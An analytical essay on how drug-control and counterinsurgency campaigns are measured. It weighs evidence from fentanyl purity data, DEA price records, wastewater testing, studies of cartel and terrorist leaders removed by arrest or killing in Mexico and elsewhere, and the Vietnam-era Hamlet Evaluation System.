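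### The dispute over fentanyl

A larger shock may have happened more recently. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue that a major disruption to the fentanyl trade, possibly due to action by the Chinese government, sharply reduced overdose deaths in the United States and Canada from the second half of 2023. They used government data and discussions among drug users on Reddit. The purity of the fentanyl powder the DEA tested fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024.

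Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested this explanation by looking at the months before purity fell. Purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. If purity controlled the number of deaths, deaths should have risen too. They rose by 9 per cent in the West, but fell by 15 per cent in the South, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 45 per cent in the Midwest.

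Overdose deaths fell by 44 to 49 per cent in every region while purity was falling, but so much else was changing that the two trends may not be linked. To show how easily such overlapping trends can mislead, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which directly affects overdoses. Both had a stronger raw correlation with deaths than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. Once the analysis allowed for shared trends over time, both correlations changed direction.

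This is good evidence that national purity alone does not explain the fall in deaths, but it does not rule out a supply shock. The regional tests cover only 15 months of rising purity and 12 months of falling purity, so they could easily miss a real effect. They also compare deaths in each region with a single national purity figure. In British Columbia, where researchers had local measurements, deaths tended to rise with fentanyl concentration, although the strength and even the direction of the relationship varied between districts.

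### Whose drugs the laboratory tests

Part of the rise and fall in the DEA's national purity figure may also reflect which powders reached the laboratory. In 2023 and 2024, the agency temporarily directed its staff to focus on wholesale samples of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer.

Police often collect price and purity data while building criminal cases, so the samples may not represent the drugs on sale. *Investigation on heroin and cocaine quality in Luxembourg* (Bourmaud, Dahm and colleagues, 2021) found that heroin and cocaine samples from customs were significantly purer than those from police. If customs supplied a larger share of the samples, average purity would rise even if the drugs on sale had not changed.

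Prices also depend on the size of the deal. In the third quarter of 1986, the median price of US cocaine was $34,500 a kilogram in deals of 1 to 10 kilograms and $27,000 in deals of 10 to 100. If agents switched from the smaller deals to the larger ones, the recorded price would fall by 22 per cent even if no dealer changed their prices.

The National Research Council advises the US government on scientific questions. In *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001), it considered the DEA's price records unsuitable for judging policy because the agents who made the purchases did not sample the market randomly.

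Reuter and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that undercover agents must bargain realistically to avoid suspicion, and that the DEA kept its price records partly so agents would know the going rate. Prices also varied by place as one would expect, with cocaine cheapest in Florida, where much of it arrived. This is good reason to think the prices were real, but it does not make the sample representative. The records are more useful for detecting a threefold jump within a few weeks than a 10 per cent change over several years, during which agents may have changed what they buy and where.

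### Demand, substitution and wastewater

Even an accurately measured price can change for reasons unrelated to supply. If a drug goes out of fashion, dealers may cut prices to keep customers, and the campaign will appear to be failing even though drug use is falling. To tell whether supply or demand has changed the price, analysts need to know how much people consume as well as what they pay.

| Purity-adjusted price | Amount consumed | Usual explanation |
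|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Supply has shrunk |
| Rises | Rises | Demand has grown |
| Falls | Rises | Supply has grown |
| Falls | Falls | Demand has shrunk |

The price per pure gram of fentanyl could help to show why deaths fell. It should have risen if a shortage was the cause, and fallen if the main cause was that fewer people were starting to use opioids, an alternative that Dasgupta and colleagues list. Purity alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

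Wastewater analysis can supply the consumption figure. People excrete residues of the drugs they take, and chemists measure these in samples from sewage works. They multiply the concentration of a residue by the flow of sewage, correct for the share of a dose that is excreted as that residue, and divide by the number of people whose homes drain to the works. If the sewage from 1,000 people contains 100 milligrams of a residue in a day, and users excrete a quarter of each dose as that residue, those people took about 400 milligrams of the drug that day.

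Researchers can repeat the method every day, and it does not depend on whom the police arrest or what users admit in a survey. *High temporal resolution monitoring of illicit drug consumption across England* reports that cocaine consumption in 2022 averaged 2,770 milligrams per 1,000 people per day, compared with 382 for heroin. Heroin consumption fell in May and slowly recovered by the end of the year.

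The fall coincided with the Taliban's announcement of a ban on growing opium poppies in Afghanistan, but the researchers say its causes remain unclear. A ban on future crops is very unlikely to have caused a heroin shortage in England within weeks, although traffickers might have held back stock in the hope of higher prices.

Laboratories can test the same sewage for several drugs, which helps to show whether users have switched from one to another. This matters because, as Reuter and colleagues noted, many heavy marijuana and cocaine users also took other drugs and might move to them when prices rose. But laboratories can miss a new synthetic drug if they are not testing for it. Wastewater analysis also measures total consumption, not the number of users, so the same fall could mean that a thousand people have cut down or that a hundred have stopped.

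### What would count as evidence of an effect

The strongest evidence that a campaign has reduced supply would be a rise in the purity-adjusted price and a fall in consumption soon after a particular operation. These changes should be greatest in the places and for the drugs the operation targeted. Deaths or hospital admissions should then fall, without a matching rise in harm from other drugs. As with seizure totals, officials should make their predictions in advance, and nobody should change how the samples are collected in the meantime.

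Prices are harder to interpret during a short blockade because traffickers can wait for it to end. In the 1980s the US Navy helped blockade the Colombian coast after the autumn marijuana harvest, in operations called Hat Trick. Smugglers seem to have responded to the second operation by storing drugs in Colombia, where marijuana and cocaine keep for about six months with little loss of quality. US retail prices did not rise. A steady price is clear evidence that a blockade has failed only if the blockade outlasts the drug stocks on both sides of it, and a brief rise in price may show only that traffickers are holding drugs back until the ships leave.

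The methamphetamine case suggests following the figures for at least 18 months after an operation and comparing them with at least a year of figures from before it. The time the market takes to return to where it would otherwise have been is also a useful measure, because it shows how quickly traffickers can replace what they lost. This recovery time is harder to judge when use was already rising, as methamphetamine use was before 1995, because a return to the old level may still be below the level use would have reached without the operation.

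Recovery time also affects how much good an operation does. If hospital admissions fall by 50 per cent and then return steadily to normal over 18 months, the operation prevents the equivalent of four and a half months of normal admissions. A 10 per cent fall that lasts five years prevents six months' worth.

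## Arrests and killings of leaders

Groups that lose a leader look for a new one, much as traffickers who lose a supplier look for another. Governments nevertheless hope that removing leaders will break a group they cannot destroy member by member. They list high-value targets, people they want to capture or kill because of their assumed importance to the group, and report how many they have removed. In the drug war, officials call this the kingpin strategy. According to *The Kingpin Strategy*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, the DEA developed it on the assumption that traffickers cannot easily replace the people who run production, transport and finance.

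### Lists of names and the posts behind them

A list of wanted leaders avoids some of the problems with counting bodies or drugs. Police can usually confirm whom they have caught, and the list has a known total. Seizing 300 tonnes of cocaine doesn't show how much got through, but arresting or killing 20 of 37 listed leaders looks like just over half the job.

President Felipe Calderón sent Mexico's army against the drug cartels in December 2006, and in March 2009 his government published a list of the 37 most wanted traffickers. By January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. This was twice as many kingpins as the two previous governments had caught, according to *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015). The campaign did badly by other output measures. The same paper reports that the president's forces seized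 considerably less cocaine and destroyed fewer drug crops than those of his predecessor, Vicente Fox. Meanwhile, the national homicide rate had climbed to 150 per cent above its level before the campaign, according to *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015).

A fixed list of wanted traffickers gets shorter as they are killed or imprisoned, and grows again only if one escapes. But the group can fill each vacant post with someone who was never on the list. Suppose a cartel has 37 senior posts, the government removes ten of the original holders a year, and each post stays empty for three months. On average, only two or three posts will be vacant at any time. The government will finish its list in under four years, when about 34 of the 37 posts will still be filled.

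If the cartel needed six months to fill each post, five would be vacant on average, and the same number of arrests would do twice as much damage. How long posts stay empty is therefore more informative than how many people are removed, but it is also much harder to find out. Vacancy figures also leave out the quality of the successor, so they would understate the damage if a cartel filled a post within a week by promoting someone who could not do the job.

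The next Mexican government, under Enrique Peña Nieto, worked from a new list of 122 people. This list may have been longer because officials included lower ranks rather than because the cartels had more leaders than before. Either way, nobody can combine the two lists into a single record of progress.

The United States kept a similar count of al-Qaeda leaders captured or killed after the attacks of September 2001. The Bush administration had proposed a campaign with many parts, but a Texas National Security Review (2021) roundtable describes the early years as overwhelmingly a series of manhunts, which senior officials believed would be "the silver bullet against terrorism". In an election debate in September 2004, President George W. Bush said that 75 per cent of known al-Qaeda leaders had been "brought to justice".

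That claim counts only known leaders, so the figure depends on what the intelligence agencies know, just as the removal rate for cocaine depended on how many shipments they had documented. If the United States knew of 40 leaders and had removed 30, the share was 75 per cent. If analysts then identified 20 more who had been there all along, it would drop to 50 per cent without any change in al-Qaeda. If the group instead promoted 30 replacements unknown to US intelligence, it would stay at 75 per cent.

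### Who counted as a leader in Afghanistan

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF, counted leaders using an open-ended category instead of a fixed list. It regularly announced how many "leaders", "facilitators" and "insurgents" its troops had killed or captured in raids, and presented these operations as among the most effective parts of its mission. In *A Knock on the Door*, Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn checked those claims against all 3,771 press releases that ISAF issued between 1 December 2009 and 30 September 2011.

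According to the announcement of Afghanistan Analysts Network's *A Knock on the Door* (2011), ISAF's press releases contained important inconsistencies, particularly over who counted as a leader. The number of "leaders" can rise because troops catch more senior people or because press officers apply the word to lower-ranking ones. A man who commands four others is a leader in some sense, but he is far easier to replace than a provincial commander.

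ISAF (2011) replied that using press releases to judge its effectiveness on the battlefield "badly misrepresents the reality" of its operations, and complained that the researchers had never consulted it. The first objection is reasonable, because press officers choose what to announce and a count of announcements cannot show whether the Taliban were growing weaker. But the criticism of ISAF's use of the word "leader" does not require a complete record of the raids. If ISAF used the term inconsistently in public, readers could not know what its totals of leaders meant, whatever its classified files contained.

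### Homicides after the removal of Mexican traffickers

Mexico has good data for testing whether removing leaders reduces violence, because the government caught many traffickers in different places and at different times. Calderón and colleagues compiled cases of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the authorities captured or killed in 73 municipalities between December 2006 and December 2010. Lieutenants ran a cartel's business in a particular area. The government said it had removed more than 150 lieutenants during the president's term but did not describe them, so the researchers searched newspapers and looked for two sources on each case.

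A simple comparison of homicides before and after each removal could mislead, because police may find it easier to catch a leader when his cartel is already splitting or fighting a rival. In that case, violence would have risen even without the arrest. Poiré and Martínez made this argument in 2011 in reply to the government's critics.

Calderón and colleagues estimated what would have happened without each removal by building a "synthetic" version of the municipality from places where the authorities had removed nobody. They weighted those places so that their combined homicides matched the real municipality's over the previous five and a half years. Suppose that 60 per cent of town A's homicides plus 40 per cent of town B's had closely matched a city's homicides until an arrest there. If A then has 10 homicides in a month and B has 20, the method predicts 14 for the city. If the city has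 19, the estimated effect of the arrest is 5 extra homicides, or 36 per cent more than predicted.

The study used homicides of men aged 15 to 39 as its measure of drug-related killings, because deaths in that group followed the government's count of such killings most closely and death certificates went back further than that count.

| Homicide victims in municipalities where a leader fell | First six months | Next six months |
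|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | +36.5% | +19.4% (not significant) |
| Everyone else | +34.0% | +33.6% (not significant) |

Calderón and colleagues conclude that the rise in these municipalities lasted about six months, but their figures are less clear. For people outside the high-risk group, the estimate hardly changed between the two periods, and it lost statistical significance because it became less precise. Even the main result is imprecise, because leaders were arrested or killed in so few places. Its standard error is consistent with a rise of anywhere from 7 to 75 per cent.

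Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect on homicides in the same municipality. But by the government's count, drug-related killings then rose about 50 per cent more in neighbouring municipalities with a port, airport or similar transport link than in other neighbouring ones. Calderón and colleagues think cartels fight hardest over such places because they need them to move drugs and can use them to tax other traffickers.

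Removing a cartel leader may cause killings for several reasons. His subordinates may fight over his job, and rival cartels may attack while the group is weak. Local gangs that used to answer to him may also give up long-distance smuggling, which is difficult, and turn to extortion and kidnapping. That change would explain why deaths rose among people who were unlikely to be traffickers.

FORRT's *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, an entry in a database of replication studies, records an attempt to reproduce the original study's results from its data and code. The attempt succeeded for 13 of 15 claims. The other two failed narrowly because both had p-values exactly on the threshold and one also had a mismatch in sample size (19,306 versus 19,036). This suggests that the calculations were sound, but it cannot show that the synthetic municipalities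 were the right comparison.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo looked only at the first leader or lieutenant the government caught from each of the five cartels, or alliances of cartels, that existed at the start of the campaign. They used a map of where each cartel had operated before the campaign to compare homicide rates in those places with rates elsewhere.

The homicide rate in the municipality of capture rose by 60 to 80 per cent and stayed high for at least a year. In more distant municipalities where the same cartel operated, it rose by 7 per cent in the first six months and by 18 per cent after a year. Lindo and Padilla-Romo estimate that these five captures led to 11,626 additional homicides, about 17 per cent of all homicides in Mexico from 2007 to 2010. They found no unusual rise before the captures. They also found no change afterwards in infant mortality or arrests for domestic violence;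 a change would have suggested that something else was going wrong in the same places. In the published version, Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2018) also report that homicides fell in the municipalities surrounding the place of capture, so some of the increase may be violence that moved from there.

The estimate for the place of capture comes from five captures at most, and three of the five people were lieutenants, whose removal had no clear local effect in the study by Calderón and colleagues. Lindo and Padilla-Romo count only the first capture, so their estimate includes the effects of any later captures that the first made possible, such as when a prisoner informs on his colleagues, whereas Calderón and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each removal. The longer-lasting increase in the first-capture study may therefore be the combined effect of a series of removals, which is arguably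 more useful for a government to know when deciding whether to begin one.

### Arrests compared with killings

Calderón and colleagues combined arrests with killings, and the five cases that Lindo and Padilla-Romo studied were all captures. The political scientist Brian Phillips compared arrests with killings in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (2015). He argues that removing a leader should weaken a criminal group and briefly reduce violence, before the group breaks up and new ones form to meet the demand for drugs. According to García-Ponce's summary of the results in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox* (2026), violence fell briefly after arrests but not after killings, and increased in the longer run.

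García-Ponce's explanation is that an arrested leader may keep some influence from prison, which discourages his subordinates from fighting over his job, whereas a death leaves the job open at once. If he is right, arrests produce a calmer period partly because they do not fully remove the leader. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the head of the Sinaloa cartel, apparently ran his business from prison, so a government that counted him as removed after his arrest would have been wrong.

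The difference could also come from the circumstances. Troops are more likely to kill a leader who has many armed guards, and his territory may be more violent for the same reason.

Phillips found a short-run fall in violence, which seems to contradict the rise that Calderón and colleagues found in the first six months. The rank of the target explains some of the difference. Phillips writes on Good Authority, a political science website, that arresting mid-level leaders is more likely to reduce violence than arresting top leaders, and Calderón and colleagues likewise found no local increase after the removal of lieutenants. Calderón and colleagues also combined arrests with killings, so they could not have detected a lull that followed arrests alone. But Lindo and Padilla-Romo looked only at captures and found that homicides rose immediately in the municipality of capture. The findings for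 the first few months therefore still conflict, and a government cannot count on a quiet period after catching a top leader.

### The killing of El Mencho

On 22 February 2026, Mexican special forces raided a hideout in Tapalpa, a small town in Jalisco, with help from US intelligence. They fatally wounded Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, or "El Mencho", who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) and was the country's most wanted trafficker. García-Ponce reports that seven of his men and 25 members of the National Guard also died. Within hours, the cartel had blocked roads, burned vehicles and attacked shops and security forces in 20 states, and Guadalajara, Mexico's second-largest city, had effectively shut down.

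El Mencho's own cartel, the CJNG, grew out of an earlier removal. According to RUSI, the Milenio cartel split in two after it lost its leader, Óscar Orlando Nava Valencia, and the faction that won control of Jalisco became the CJNG. The CJNG also gained when the United States arrested Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada of the Sinaloa cartel in 2024 and his followers went to war with El Chapo's sons. According to New Lines Institute's *With a Kingpin’s Death, Mexico Crosses a Cartel Red Line*, the sons were losing ground and allied with the CJNG, their historic rival, which extended the CJNG's reach. The institute also says the arrest did not significantly reduce drug trafficking to the United States, although it gives no figures.

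García-Ponce gives some reasons why the CJNG might not break up in the same way. It resembled a network of regional franchises, held together by coordination and El Mencho's personal authority. Regional bosses used to running their own territory might divide the country between them instead of fighting over all of it, though much depends on how many of El Mencho's inner circle survived. The government could also follow the raid with action against the cartel's finances and regional commanders, and García-Ponce thinks sustained US pressure makes that more likely than it was after earlier operations. However, the cartel's loose structure would also let it carry on without El Mencho.

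Because the troops killed El Mencho rather than arresting him, Phillips's results give no reason to expect even a short lull in violence. Calderón and colleagues found the clearest increase in the six months after a leader's removal, a period that ended in August 2026 for this raid. Homicides in Tapalpa would be a poor test of the raid's effect, because El Mencho was hiding there and his business was elsewhere. Lindo and Padilla-Romo's method suits a network of this size much better, since it compares all the places where a cartel operates with places where it does not.

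National homicide totals can mislead in either direction. If homicides were already falling before February, a continued fall would not show that the raid had helped. A burst of reprisals in the first week could raise the total without showing that the raid had failed. Evidence about supply can mislead too, because fentanyl in the United States was losing purity well before the raid, and a further drop could be part of that trend.

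### Terrorist and insurgent groups

Researchers who study political violence have generally reached more favourable conclusions. The best-known sceptic is Jenna Jordan. University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports that she examined 298 incidents since 1945 in which a government had targeted the leaders of a terrorist group. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), she found that groups whose leaders had been targeted collapsed less often than groups that had not lost a leader this way, 70 per cent of which collapsed. She also warned that surviving groups might become more lethal under younger and more radical leaders.

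This comparison has a serious weakness, because governments do not choose their targets at random. They spend more effort on large and durable groups, and a small group may fall apart before anyone finds its leader. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that removing a leader has no effect, 90 per cent of small groups and 40 per cent of large groups collapse, and governments reach the leaders of large groups much more often.

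| | Small groups | Large groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that lose their leader | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Number of these that collapse | 9 | 24 | 33 (47%) |
| Groups that keep their leader | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Number of these that collapse | 81 | 16 | 97 (75%) |

Groups that lost their leader seem much more likely to survive, even though the loss made no difference to any of them.

Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), studied how long groups last, using a hazard model. This estimates the chance that a surviving group will end in the next period, and whether that chance changes after the group loses its leader. A group that collapses after six months with its leader still in place therefore doesn't count as evidence that keeping a leader shortens a group's life. Price found that groups that had lost a leader ended significantly sooner than others. He argues that removing a leader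 works when the group depends on him and cannot easily replace him, and that terrorist groups generally meet both conditions.

A survival analysis detailed in Fair Observer covered 204 removals of leaders and 95 other changes of leadership, such as when leaders died naturally, resigned, lost their position or made peace with the government. Every type of turnover made groups more likely to end. The result for natural deaths supports the idea that leaders matter, because those deaths don't depend on how hard a government is trying. Cases where a leader accepted a ceasefire and entered politics are weaker evidence, because that may itself be how the group ended.

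### Failed attempts as a comparison

A hazard model still cannot rule out that leaders are caught when the government is already winning. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), tried to solve this by comparing successful attempts to remove a leader with failed ones. In both cases the government had found a leader and tried to remove him, so the campaigns should have reached a similar stage. Whether the attempt succeeded often depended on luck. During the US expedition into Mexico in 1916, for example, agents got into Pancho Villa's camp and poisoned his coffee. He reportedly drank at least half of it but became only slightly ill.

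Johnston identified 118 attempts to capture or kill insurgent leaders in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and found that 46 of the attempts succeeded. He left out rumoured plots and operations in which the leader had escaped before anyone made an attempt. If luck decided which attempts succeeded, successes and failures should have happened under similar conditions. They did not differ significantly in democracy, income, military strength, terrain or distance from the capital, though successes tended to come in more populous countries.

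A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt to arrest or kill its leader than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. Both effects are very large, given that only about 9 per cent of campaigns ended in a typical year. But adding 27 points to that base rate would still leave almost two-thirds of insurgencies fighting at the end of the year in which they lost their leader.

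The gap could also have appeared because failed attempts made things worse, for instance if a bomb missed the leader and enraged the people nearby. Johnston therefore compared successful and failed attempts with similar years with no attempt. Success made the campaign 28 percentage points more likely to end, while failure made it 1 to 3 points less likely to end, a difference that was not statistically significant.

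Johnston's results for violence deserve less confidence than his result for the end of the campaign, because they depend heavily on the choice of model. When he controlled for the region and the method of attack, successful removals coincided with at least 80 per cent fewer deaths and 52 to 81 per cent fewer insurgent attacks. Without those controls, neither effect was statistically significant. The result for the end of the campaign barely changed between models.

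Luck may not explain all the successes either. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64 per cent of the time and bombs only 29 per cent, and a government that can send troops into a rebel camp probably controls more of the surrounding country. Johnston controlled for the method of attack, but not for every advantage that might have helped the government both remove the leader and win the war. His data are also yearly, so they don't show whether a leader was captured before or after a victory in the same year. An army might, for example, have caught the leader only after overrunning the last rebel stronghold.

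Johnston cautions that removing a leader does not guarantee success and is more likely to help as part of a wider campaign than on its own. He cites the Shining Path in Peru, whose bid for power collapsed after the capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992, as a case in which the leader was hard to replace.

### Different outcomes, different answers

Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted as success.

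| Study | Type of group | Outcome | What happened after removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | Terrorist | Whether the group collapsed | Collapsed less often than other groups |
| Price | Terrorist | How long the group lasted | Ended sooner |
| Johnston | Insurgent | End of the campaign and government victory | Both more likely |
| | | Deaths and attacks | Fewer in most versions |
| Calderón and colleagues | Drug trafficking | Homicides | Rose by about a third for six months |
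| Lindo and Padilla-Romo | Drug trafficking | Homicides | Rose by 60–80% for at least a year at the place of capture |
| Phillips | Drug trafficking | Violence | Fell briefly after arrests, then rose |

A group can end while the harm it did increases. In 1989 Mexico arrested Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, a co-founder of the Guadalajara cartel. His regional managers became independent and formed four new cartels, in Sinaloa, Tijuana, Juárez and the Gulf. Measured by group survival, the arrest was a success, because the Guadalajara cartel no longer existed, but the number of organisations rose from one to four. The effect on homicides would take years to measure, because the new cartels' wars over territory came later.

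Homicides can rise after a cartel loses its leader even when the removal has weakened it, because rivals attack when they think it has become weaker. It can then be true that the count is correct, the leader mattered and nobody adequate has replaced him, which are the first three premises of a degradation campaign. The last premise, that weakening the group reduces harm, is still false because the loss of capacity causes more deaths.

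None of these studies measured drug supply, although reducing it is the reason the United States usually gives for pursuing traffickers. RUSI credits the kingpin strategy with a role in destroying Colombia's Medellín and Cali cartels, but reports that coca growing and cocaine production there have increased enormously since the police killed Pablo Escobar in 1993. Destroying the two largest organisations in the market was therefore not enough to shrink it, although production might have grown even faster if they had survived.

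Phillips suggests that the type of group matters as well as the outcome. A terrorist group needs supporters who believe in its cause, and losing a famous leader can reduce its momentum and public sympathy. A cartel needs customers, who do not care who runs it, and the profits attract successors. This fits Price's condition that the leader must be hard to replace. The distinction between types of group is not a strict rule, though. Price and Jordan disagree about the same kind of group, and Jordan has found that more bureaucratic organisations suffer less from losing a leader, whatever their cause.

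### Justice, deterrence and the state's authority

Governments have reasons to pursue leaders even when doing so does not reduce violence. When El Chapo escaped from prison in 2015, Phillips wrote that Mexico should "of course" try to recapture him, though he expected the result to be mostly symbolic. A state that lets a mass murderer live openly because his arrest might start a war has given him a kind of immunity. Lindo and Padilla-Romo qualify their own results in a similar way, writing that establishing the rule of law was one of Mexico's aims and that the strategy might still reduce violence in the long run.

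A list of names is a suitable measure if the aim is to bring 37 particular people to justice, since it then does not matter who has taken over their jobs. But the list should record trials and convictions, and it should count suspects killed in raids separately from those found guilty in court. Mexico's figure of 20 combined the captured with the killed.

Deterrence is harder to establish. García-Ponce argues that El Mayo's arrest showed senior traffickers that even the most powerful of them can end up in a US courtroom, and that this may change how potential successors think. If it does, fewer people should compete for the top jobs, or new leaders should behave differently from the old ones. The fighting in Sinaloa after the arrest suggests that plenty of people still wanted power there. García-Ponce also cites research which found that targeting bosses can make them more short-sighted and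 more likely to break peaceful agreements. A boss who expects to be removed soon has little reason to protect a truce that would take years to benefit him.

How a government chooses its targets may decide whether the threat of arrest or killing has any useful effect. Lessing compared Brazil, Colombia and Mexico and found that crackdowns were more likely to succeed when the state made them conditional on a cartel's use of violence, according to Calderón and colleagues. A list that ranks people by importance gives a leader no reason to order fewer killings, because he will stay on it either way. If a government announced that it would go after whichever cartel killed the most people, each leader could lower his risk by restraining his men. This policy would be hard to defend in court or to victims, because it would mean leaving some murderers alone for the time being.

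Leaders can also try to deter governments. The New Lines Institute interprets the attacks after El Mencho's death as partly an attempt to restore an unspoken rule that governments leave the top men alone. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government rejected this rule by going ahead with the raid. But it then could not keep order in Guadalajara, the capital of the state where the raid took place, and García-Ponce doubts that it could control the many other areas where the CJNG operates.

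## Territorial control and violence as measures of outcome

Analysts who distrust counts of dead fighters, seized drugs or captured leaders usually advise governments to measure outcomes instead. In a war against insurgents, the most common outcome measures are territorial control and the level of violence. Both are closer to the campaign's purpose than those counts are. But someone still has to collect the information in places where that is dangerous, and then work out why a district has little violence.

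### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

In January 1967 the US mission in Saigon started the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to measure the South Vietnamese government's control of the countryside. Every month, the American officer advising each district graded its hamlets from A, the most secure, to E. Hamlets under Viet Cong control had their own category. The grades covered both security and development, such as schools, clinics and public works.

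In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) tested these grades for the US Army. They questioned advisers in 40 districts, and in 28 of those districts Vietnamese interviewers also spoke to 543 villagers and 66 local officials. The researchers graded 106 hamlets from the villagers' answers, and as many as they could from the hamlet chiefs' answers. Their analysts then weighed both to produce a third set of grades. A correlation of 1 with the advisers' grades would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no relationship.

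| Source of the comparison grades | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the HES was "basically sound" for following security trends down to the district level, but not good enough for judging a particular condition in a particular hamlet. They tested its reliability, meaning whether different observers agreed, but could not test its validity because nobody had a true measure of government control to compare it with.

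Even the evidence of reliability is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Of the 40 advisers, 18 named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, so some of the agreement with chiefs came from asking the same people twice. The advisers' overall grades were within one letter of the villagers' in 69 per cent of hamlets, but chance would have produced 67 per cent. When the two differed by more than a letter, the adviser almost always gave the higher grade. In the advisers' defence, villagers knew too little about security for the researchers to compare grades on that topic separately, and errors in the interviews would have lowered every correlation.

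Advisers also knew least about the most dangerous places. Of the 11 who thought security in their district was poor, seven had visited fewer than 60 per cent of their hamlets, compared with six of the other 28. The interviewers did not enter any hamlet graded E or under Viet Cong control, so the study tested the grades only where the government had some control.

A hamlet's grade could change because an adviser had learned more about it, even if the hamlet itself had not changed. Pool and colleagues suggested marking such changes with an asterisk. Advisers changed the most grades at the beginning and in the middle of their tours, but Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers raised grades over a tour to show progress.

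### From answers to a grade

Under a new version of the system, introduced in 1969, advisers no longer chose the grade. Instead, they helped to answer 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer worked out the grade (Dell and Querubin 2017, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*). Most of the questions belonged to one of 19 topics. For each topic, the computer began by assuming that the hamlet was equally likely to be an A, B, C, D or E. It then revised those chances using a table of how often hamlets of each grade would receive each answer.

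Suppose that half of A hamlets would give a certain answer, along with 30 per cent of B hamlets, 10 per cent of C, 10 per cent of D and no E hamlets. After that answer, the hamlet has a 50 per cent chance of being an A, 30 per cent of being a B, and 10 per cent each of being a C or a D. With 5 points for an A, 4 for a B and so on down to 1 for an E, its expected score is:

*0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2*

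If the topic had only this question, the computer would round 4.2 to 4, a B. It then combined the rounded scores for the 19 topics two or three at a time until one grade was left. To combine two scores, it averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B.

The formula was less objective than it looked, because its tables of probabilities came from a survey of military officers. Their answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Dell and Querubin still report that large changes in the grade correlated closely with changes in security. Asking more questions may not have added much information, since RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation the ratings shared.

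Feichtinger (2022) concludes in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that the HES could not adequately capture the dynamics of the war, especially the movement of refugees. Such movement can distort any measure based on the share of people living in secure places. If 10,000 people live in a secure town and 10,000 in insecure villages, half the population is secure. If fighting drives 5,000 villagers into the town, the share rises to 75 per cent, although the government has gained no villages. Some American strategists wanted people to move in this way. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that moving people from the countryside to the cities on a massive scale was the effective answer to a rural revolution.

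### How the grades affected the bombing

Air force planners considered the overall grade, among other factors, when choosing where to bomb. They saw only the rounded letter, and the computer never printed or saved the exact scores behind it. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington, and the answers on computer tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. With both, they could recalculate every score.

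A topic score of 4.4999 was rounded to 4 and a score of 4.5001 to 5, which could change a hamlet's overall grade. Two hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold were practically the same, but planners saw a B for one and an A for the other. Dell and Querubin compared about 12,200 hamlets close to these thresholds. In the quarter after grading, the share of months with air or artillery fire near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28 per cent. The difference continued at 4.4 points until the US withdrawal.

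Several checks suggest that the grade caused this difference. Hamlets on the two sides of a line had previously received similar amounts of bombing. During a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a line made no difference. The grade also did not immediately change where ground troops, naval forces or South Vietnamese militias operated. Any later difference in Viet Cong activity therefore probably came from the bombing.

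| Condition in the hamlet or village | Average | Estimated effect of average bombing compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad of local people | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a month | 16% | +9 points |
| Government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

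Bombing made villages less secure, which lowered their next grade and brought more bombing. An official who saw only the falling grade could have concluded that more force was needed, when force had helped cause the fall. The increase in village squads is especially informative because their members were local. A new squad meant that people there had joined, whereas main-force units could have moved in from elsewhere.

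The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. Crossing a line changed bombing by 4.4 percentage points, and the table scales the result up about sixfold, to the difference between no bombing and the average of 26 per cent. For guerrilla squads, the standard error allows for an effect of about 5 to 49 points. The result for attacks narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also applies mainly to bombing with limited intelligence, because planners who knew of an important target would have hit it regardless of the hamlet's grade.

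Most of the outcomes come from the HES itself, so an adviser could have reported more Viet Cong activity to justify the bombing. Dell and Querubin found similar patterns in military records and in public opinion surveys conducted by Vietnamese interviewers. South Vietnamese officials kept collecting HES data for a year after the Americans left, and the effects estimated for that year did not differ significantly from the earlier ones.

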